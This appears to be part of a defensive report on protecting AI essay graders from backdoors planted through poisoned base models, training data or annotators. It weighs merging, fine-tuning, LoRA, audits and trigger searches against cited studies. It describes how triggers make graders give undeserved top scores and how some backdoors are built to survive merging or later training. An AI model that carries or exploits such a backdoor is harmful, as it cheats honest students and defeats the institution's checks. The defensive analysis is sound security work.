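½(w₀ + a) + ½(w₀ + b) = w₀ + ½a + ½b

Two graders can be merged by averaging the weight changes each gained in fine-tuning. If an attacker planted a backdoor while fine-tuning only the first grader, merging halves the changes that carry it. If both graders learned to mark essays in similar ways, their weight changes have much in common, so the average keeps roughly all of the marking skill.

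Halving the change in the weights can remove the behaviour completely because the grader has to choose one score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the trigger pushes the grader six points towards the top score and an essay's poor quality pushes it four points away, so the essay gets the top score. Merging halves the trigger's push to three points, and the essay then gets the low score it deserves. A better essay, whose quality pushes the grader only two points away, would still get the top score. Influences in real networks do not add up so simply, but the example suggests why merging might remove a backdoor for very weak work and leave it in place for mediocre work.

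Arora, He and colleagues (2024) were the first to propose merging models as a defence, in *Here's a Free Lunch*. They trained BERT models to judge whether film reviews were positive, planted a different backdoor in each of five models, and merged them in various combinations. The last column of the table gives the rate at which a clean model makes the same mistake on triggered reviews, which is the lowest rate to expect from any repair.

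| Trigger | Backdoored model alone | Merged with one clean model | All five merged with the clean model | Clean model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100% | 59.3% | 12.7% | 8.6% |
| Inserted sentence | 100% | 34.7% | 3.9% | 3.8% |
| Sentence structure | 95.7% | 38.5% | 19.2% | 16.8% |
| Substituted synonyms | 97.9% | 66.1% | 32.0% | 21.5% |
| Words typical of one label | 81.5% | 58.0% | 47.5% | 41.4% |

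Merging with one clean model left much of each backdoor intact. Merging all six models worked much better, even though five of them had backdoors, because each backdoored model contributed only a sixth of the average. Accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed at about 93%. The 47.5% in the bottom row is high, but it is only six percentage points above the clean model's rate.

### When merging fails

Merging cannot dilute a backdoor in the base model, because the merged grader keeps all of w₀. The backdoor survives at full strength unless fine-tuning has weakened it. Merging requires models with the same architecture, and developers normally merge models that share a base. A university that downloaded a poisoned base model, built two graders on it and averaged them would gain little. The same problem can arise with a clean base if both graders learned from the same dishonest annotator's marks, because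 a and b would then both contain the backdoor.

Tong and colleagues partly tested this by merging two poisoned graders. One scored answers individually (pointwise) and the other chose between two answers (pairwise), so the trigger led to different outputs in each. That may be why the merged grader's scores recovered, although it doesn't explain why so much of the pairwise backdoor remained. Merging two pointwise graders with the same backdoor would be a harder test.

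The choice of clean model also matters. When Arora and colleagues merged the model containing the rare-word backdoor with one trained on a different set of film reviews, the attack still worked 99.5% of the time. With a model trained on Amazon product reviews instead, the rate was 78%. Merging the backdoored model with both of these and a third, trained on Yelp reviews, reduced the rate to 13.1%. Merging was also less effective when the attacker had trained for longer. In one test, the backdoored model was trained for nine passes through its data and the clean model for only three, and the attack worked 67.3% of the time after merging. Longer training probably changes the weights more, so the half of the change that remains after merging is still large.

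An attacker can also plan for merging. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) tested such an attack on averages of two to seven models.

| Models merged | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 91.7% |
| 3 | 87.5% |
| 4 | 16.7% |
| 5 | 4.2% |
| 6 or 7 | 0% |

Each of these rates equals a whole number of successes out of 24, so the test set may have been very small. The drop between three and four models is still too large to be due to chance. Tong and colleagues merged only two models, which would not have been enough here. A university may also struggle to find five other graders with the same architecture from sources it trusts.

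### Why fine-tuning cleaned a reviewer but not a recommender

Li and colleagues had much less success than Tong and colleagues in removing backdoors. They tested four defences on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. One backdoor made it recommend a restaurant chain, and another made it state a falsehood about a company. The defences were:

- **Fine-tuning** on 200 clean examples of general instructions and answers.
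- **Pruning**, which sets the least important weights to zero, in this case half of them. A backdoor might depend on weights that ordinary text hardly uses.
- **CleanGen**, which checks words as the model writes them and replaces those that look suspicious.
- **CROW**, which trains the model so that its internal activity changes smoothly from one layer to the next, since a trigger can cause a sudden jump.

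| Hidden behaviour | No defence | Fine-tuning | Pruning | CleanGen | CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommending the chain | 96.3% | 73.5% | 71.4% | 75.5% | 89.8% |
| Stating the falsehood | 98.3% | 68.8% | 78.5% | 90.2% | 93.1% |

These figures are for the naturally worded triggers that an AI agent wrote. Backdoors with cruder triggers were not much easier to remove, and the lowest backdoor success rate for any combination of trigger and defence was 64%.

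The restaurant figures are higher than the backdoor's remaining effect, because the researchers counted any answer that sensibly mentioned the chain, and a clean model did so in 33% of answers to such questions. With that baseline subtracted, fine-tuning reduced the backdoor's effect from about 63 percentage points to about 40. A similar baseline can't explain the results for the other behaviour, because a clean model would hardly ever state the falsehood.

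The same team got the opposite result with the model that reviews scientific papers. After they fine-tuned it with three passes over new, clean data, the share of triggered papers that it recommended for strong acceptance fell to zero at every level of poisoning, from as high as 56%. With 100 test papers, the true rate after cleaning is probably below 4%. Li and colleagues give no figure for the quality of the cleaned model's reviews, so the cleaning may have made them worse.

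They suggest that a model which has to relearn a difficult skill replaces the backdoor with honest reviewing. The choice of clean data is a simpler explanation. Many honest reviews reject weak papers, so training on them directly counters a habit of accepting such papers. A sample of 200 general instructions would contain few questions about where to eat, so it would do little to correct the restaurant backdoor. The reviewer's backdoor was also weaker before the cleaning. Fine-tuning the restaurant model on a few thousand honest restaurant recommendations would help to distinguish between these explanations.

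Other results give the data explanation some support. Wen and colleagues' length-triggered backdoor partly survived fine-tuning on an unrelated task. But cleaning a model on its own task does not always work, since Cui and colleagues' durable backdoor survived such cleaning almost intact.

Nobody appears to have published a test of a grader backdoor designed to survive later training. Tong and colleagues and Li and colleagues both repaired backdoors that were not designed to survive it, so their results probably show fine-tuning at its most effective. Cui and colleagues' result involves a model that labels texts as positive or negative, which is similar enough to a grader that the result should worry anyone who plans to rely on fine-tuning alone.

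### Low-rank fine-tuning

A developer can also try to stop poisoned data from planting a backdoor in the first place. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves each original weight matrix W fixed and learns a small correction to it:

W′ = W + sBA

If W is a d × d matrix, then B is d × r and A is r × d. The rank r is small, and s is a scaling factor. With d = 4,096 and r = 8, training adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million, or 0.4% as many. The hope is that such a small correction can learn the task but lacks the capacity to also learn the link between a trigger and the attacker's target.

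Researchers at Nanyang Technological University (NTU) tested this defence against their own attack, ProAttack, which uses a particular wording of the instructions as its trigger and correctly labelled training data. NTU Singapore's *Sneakier way to induce AI models into giving wrong answers* reports that the attacked model wrongly answered "no treatment needed" 78% to 81% of the time in a test on radiology reports. Help Net Security's *A nearly undetectable LLM attack needs only a handful of poisoned samples* reports that LoRA substantially reduced the attack's success on several text classification tasks and mostly preserved clean accuracy. The protection weakened as LoRA's rank rose. Zhao Shuai, the study's first author, told Help Net Security that the right rank depends on the task, so a developer would have to tune it for each grader.

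A more serious limit for graders is that the researchers designed the defence for poison with correct labels. Someone who can only put text on the web has to use that kind of poison, and such an attacker got almost no top scores from Tong and colleagues' grader anyway. A dishonest annotator can attach false scores, and LoRA seems to offer little protection against false labels. Arora and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama and Mistral models with rank-8 LoRA, and the rare-word backdoor worked more than 99% of the time before merging. Li and colleagues also planted backdoors with LoRA. Tong and colleagues changed all of their grader's weights, so it is unknown whether LoRA would have weakened their attack.

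LoRA can also preserve a backdoor that is already in the base model. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, explain this with a simple model of a classifier. Its correction has to outweigh the backdoor's influence, which it does if the scaling factor s is larger than:

s* = [β ÷ (κ − τ)] × (σ_W ÷ σ_BA)

β measures how strongly the original weights favour the attacker's label on a triggered input, κ measures how strongly the correction favours the right label on a clean input, and τ measures how much the trigger can disturb the correction's effect. σ_W and σ_BA are the most that the original weights and the correction, respectively, can amplify an input. The formula requires κ to be larger than τ. In an invented example where β is 0.4, κ is 0.5, τ is 0.1 and σ_W is 20 times σ_BA, s* is 20, so a developer who used a scaling factor of 2 would have no assurance that the backdoor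 was gone.

The paper's statement of this result has a gap. It defines β as a minimum strength for the backdoor, but the result needs the actual strength, since a stronger backdoor takes a larger correction to outweigh. The general point does not depend on this detail. In the BERT and RoBERTa models that Luong and Chen measured, the correction was much smaller than the original weights in every layer. They propose a modified version of LoRA that enlarges the correction and steers it away from the main directions of the original weights, and report that it removes much more of a backdoor with little loss of accuracy.

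The choice of method therefore depends on which part of the supply chain a developer distrusts. If the base model is trusted but the marked essays come from strangers, LoRA makes some sense, though only against poisoned essays that are correctly labelled. Full fine-tuning is the better choice when the developer trusts the essays but doubts the base model.

LoRA also creates a route of attack, because people publish their corrections as separate files, called adapters, for others to download. Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, studied a defence that removes from each part of an adapter the direction that best separates triggered from ordinary inputs. It takes seconds and doesn't require knowing the trigger, because harmless polite phrases can stand in for it. When they added the trigger to 1,000 clean test inputs, the defence reduced the backdoor's success rate from 70.3%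 to 0%. But they warn that the weights may still contain the backdoor even when the rate is zero. More harmless training might bring the behaviour back, as it did in the replication of *Sleeper Agents*. A university that updates its grader each year should therefore repeat its checks after every update.

### Records and test essays

An institution needs a record of each grader's base model, any adapters and merged models that went into it, and who marked each training essay. When someone discovers a poisoned base model or a dishonest annotator, the institution can then tell which of its graders are affected. If an annotator was dishonest, it can delete that person's examples and train again from a clean copy. The record should also cover questions and rubrics, because Tong and colleagues' triggers also worked in those.

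Microsoft's security team recommends comparing every saved copy of a model with its declared base model before use and after each update, according to Help Net Security's article on the Lazarus attack. Models built in-house need the same check, since an attacker could alter the weights through a compromised account or storage system. The comparison would not detect a backdoor already in the base model.

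An institution can also keep a secret set of essays marked by experienced examiners, and test the grader on them before adopting it and after each update. This would probably have exposed several of the graders that Tong and colleagues poisoned with a style or a sentence structure, but not the one with the rare-word backdoor, which left accuracy on clean inputs intact. The set should be fairly large, because a measured accuracy can easily be off by ten percentage points with 80 essays and by about five with 400.

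### A second grader

A second grader that does not respond to the trigger offers much stronger protection. With one grader, an attacker with 20 weak submissions and a backdoor that works 93.8% of the time can expect about 19 top scores. If a submission needs the top score from both graders, and the second gives it to weak work 5% of the time, the expected number of successes falls to 20 × 0.938 × 0.05, or about 0.9, assuming the graders err independently. Even if their errors coincide, the expected number cannot exceed 20 × 0.05 = 1, because every success requires a top score from the second grader.

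Averaging the two scores would protect much less. A weak answer that got 4.9 from the backdoored grader and 1.6 from the other would average 3.25, which might well be a pass.

Requiring two top scores also hurts honest students, because graders often disagree. If the second grader gave the top score to 80% of the essays that deserved it, one in five deserving students would lose the top score. An institution can avoid this by sending disagreements to a person. Suppose the first grader gives top scores to 2,000 deserving essays and 19 forged ones. The second would disagree about 400 of the deserving essays and 18 of the forged ones, so a person would read 418 essays and see nearly all the forgeries.

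The calculation depends on the second grader not having the same backdoor. Using a different base model removes one common source, but the graders could still share a backdoor through their training data. Tong and colleagues' attack worked on graders built from Mistral, Qwen and Llama models, so an annotator whose marks went into both training sets could corrupt both graders even if their base models differed. The two graders should therefore also learn from essays marked by different people. Even then, a hidden instruction in a submission could fool both.

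### Re-grading a random sample

People can also mark a random sample of the essays again without seeing the grader's score. If they re-grade a share r of all top scores, and k of those scores are forged, the chance that the sample contains at least one forgery is:

1 − (1 − r)ᵏ

| Forged top scores among 20 weak submissions | Chance of catching at least one by re-grading 5% | Share to re-grade for a 95% chance |
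|---|---|---|
| 19 (the backdoor at release) | 62% | 15% |
| 4 (a backdoor that works 20% of the time) | 19% | 53% |
| 1 | 5% | 95% |

Cleaning the grader makes this audit less likely to catch anyone, because there are fewer forgeries to find. An attacker who gets one top score and stops will probably escape, but the risk grows for one who continues. With four forged scores a term and a 5% sample, the audit has an 87% chance of catching at least one within ten terms.

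The audit sample should include more than top scores. After further fine-tuning, Tong and colleagues' grader scored many triggered answers about a point too high but gave few of them a 5, so an audit of only top scores would have missed most of the damage. Including essays just above the pass mark would catch some of these, and including very low marks could reveal an attack meant to lower a rival's score.

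One essay with an undeserved mark doesn't prove that anyone cheated, because graders make large mistakes even without a backdoor. The grader's written comments may help explain the mark, but Tong and colleagues concluded that checking for conflicts between comments and scores does not work as a way to detect a backdoor. They had poisoned their data by changing the score and leaving the criticism in the comments, so they expected a backdoored grader to write comments that did not fit its scores. When they asked a Llama model with 70 billion parameters to look for such conflicts, it flagged 26% of the answers with the rare trigger word and 77.5% of the clean ones.

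Their prompt may have been at fault. Under its instructions, the model should answer "yes" when the comments contradict the score, but in its five examples the answer is "yes" when the two agree and "no" when they conflict. If the model followed the examples, the results are reversed, and the check caught about 74% of the triggered answers and wrongly flagged 22.5% of the clean ones. That false-alarm rate would still be far too high for an automatic penalty, but the check would help a person decide which essays to read first.

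### Looking for what the lucky essays share

An attacker who uses one trigger many times leaves a pattern. The institution can collect the essays that scored much higher than another grader or the student's earlier work would suggest, and look for features that are unusually common among them. It does not have to guess the trigger beforehand.

Suppose that, of 10,000 essays, 300 score unexpectedly high through ordinary error and 20 others contain the trigger phrase. If the backdoor works on 19 of those 20, the phrase appears in 19 of the 319 surprising essays. It would be expected in fewer than one by chance, so it stands out. If the backdoor works on only four, the phrase appears in four of 304 surprising essays. Any one phrase this rare has about a 0.4% chance of appearing that often by accident, but if the essays contain 10,000 other phrases that are equally rare, a few dozen of them will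 also appear in at least four of the surprising essays by chance.

The institution can then test each suspicious phrase by adding it to weak essays of known quality and grading them again. A backdoor that works 94% of the time would probably raise the score of the first essay tested. If it works 20% of the time, the institution would need about 14 essays for a 95% chance of seeing at least one jump in score, assuming that the essays respond independently. The institution should also test harmless phrases of the same length, since any addition can change a score. A trigger that is a style or a sentence structure would be harder to find this way, because there is no fixed phrase to count or to copy into another essay.

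### Why rewriting submissions may be unfair

Tong and colleagues rule out having another model rewrite every submission before grading to try to destroy any trigger. People use language models to grade partly because the models can judge style as well as content, and rewriting changes the style, so good writers could lose marks and poor writers could gain them. The rewriting might also change an argument or remove a necessary qualification, and the student would then get a mark for something they had not written. The objection is weaker for short factual answers, where only the content counts.

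Deleting suspicious words has similar problems. When Tong and colleagues used the ONION filter to flag answers, it flagged 94% of those with the rare word but also 82.5% of the clean ones. If the filter had deleted words instead, it would have altered most of the clean answers.

Rewriting texts does not reliably work either. The NTU researchers tested four defences against ProAttack, including translating texts into another language and back, and none stopped it on every dataset. A trigger such as a laboratory's name would probably also survive rewriting, because a faithful rewrite has to keep the name.

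A fairer method is to grade the original and use a rewritten copy only as a check. If the copy scores much lower, a person reads the original, and the student keeps the first mark unless that person disagrees with it.
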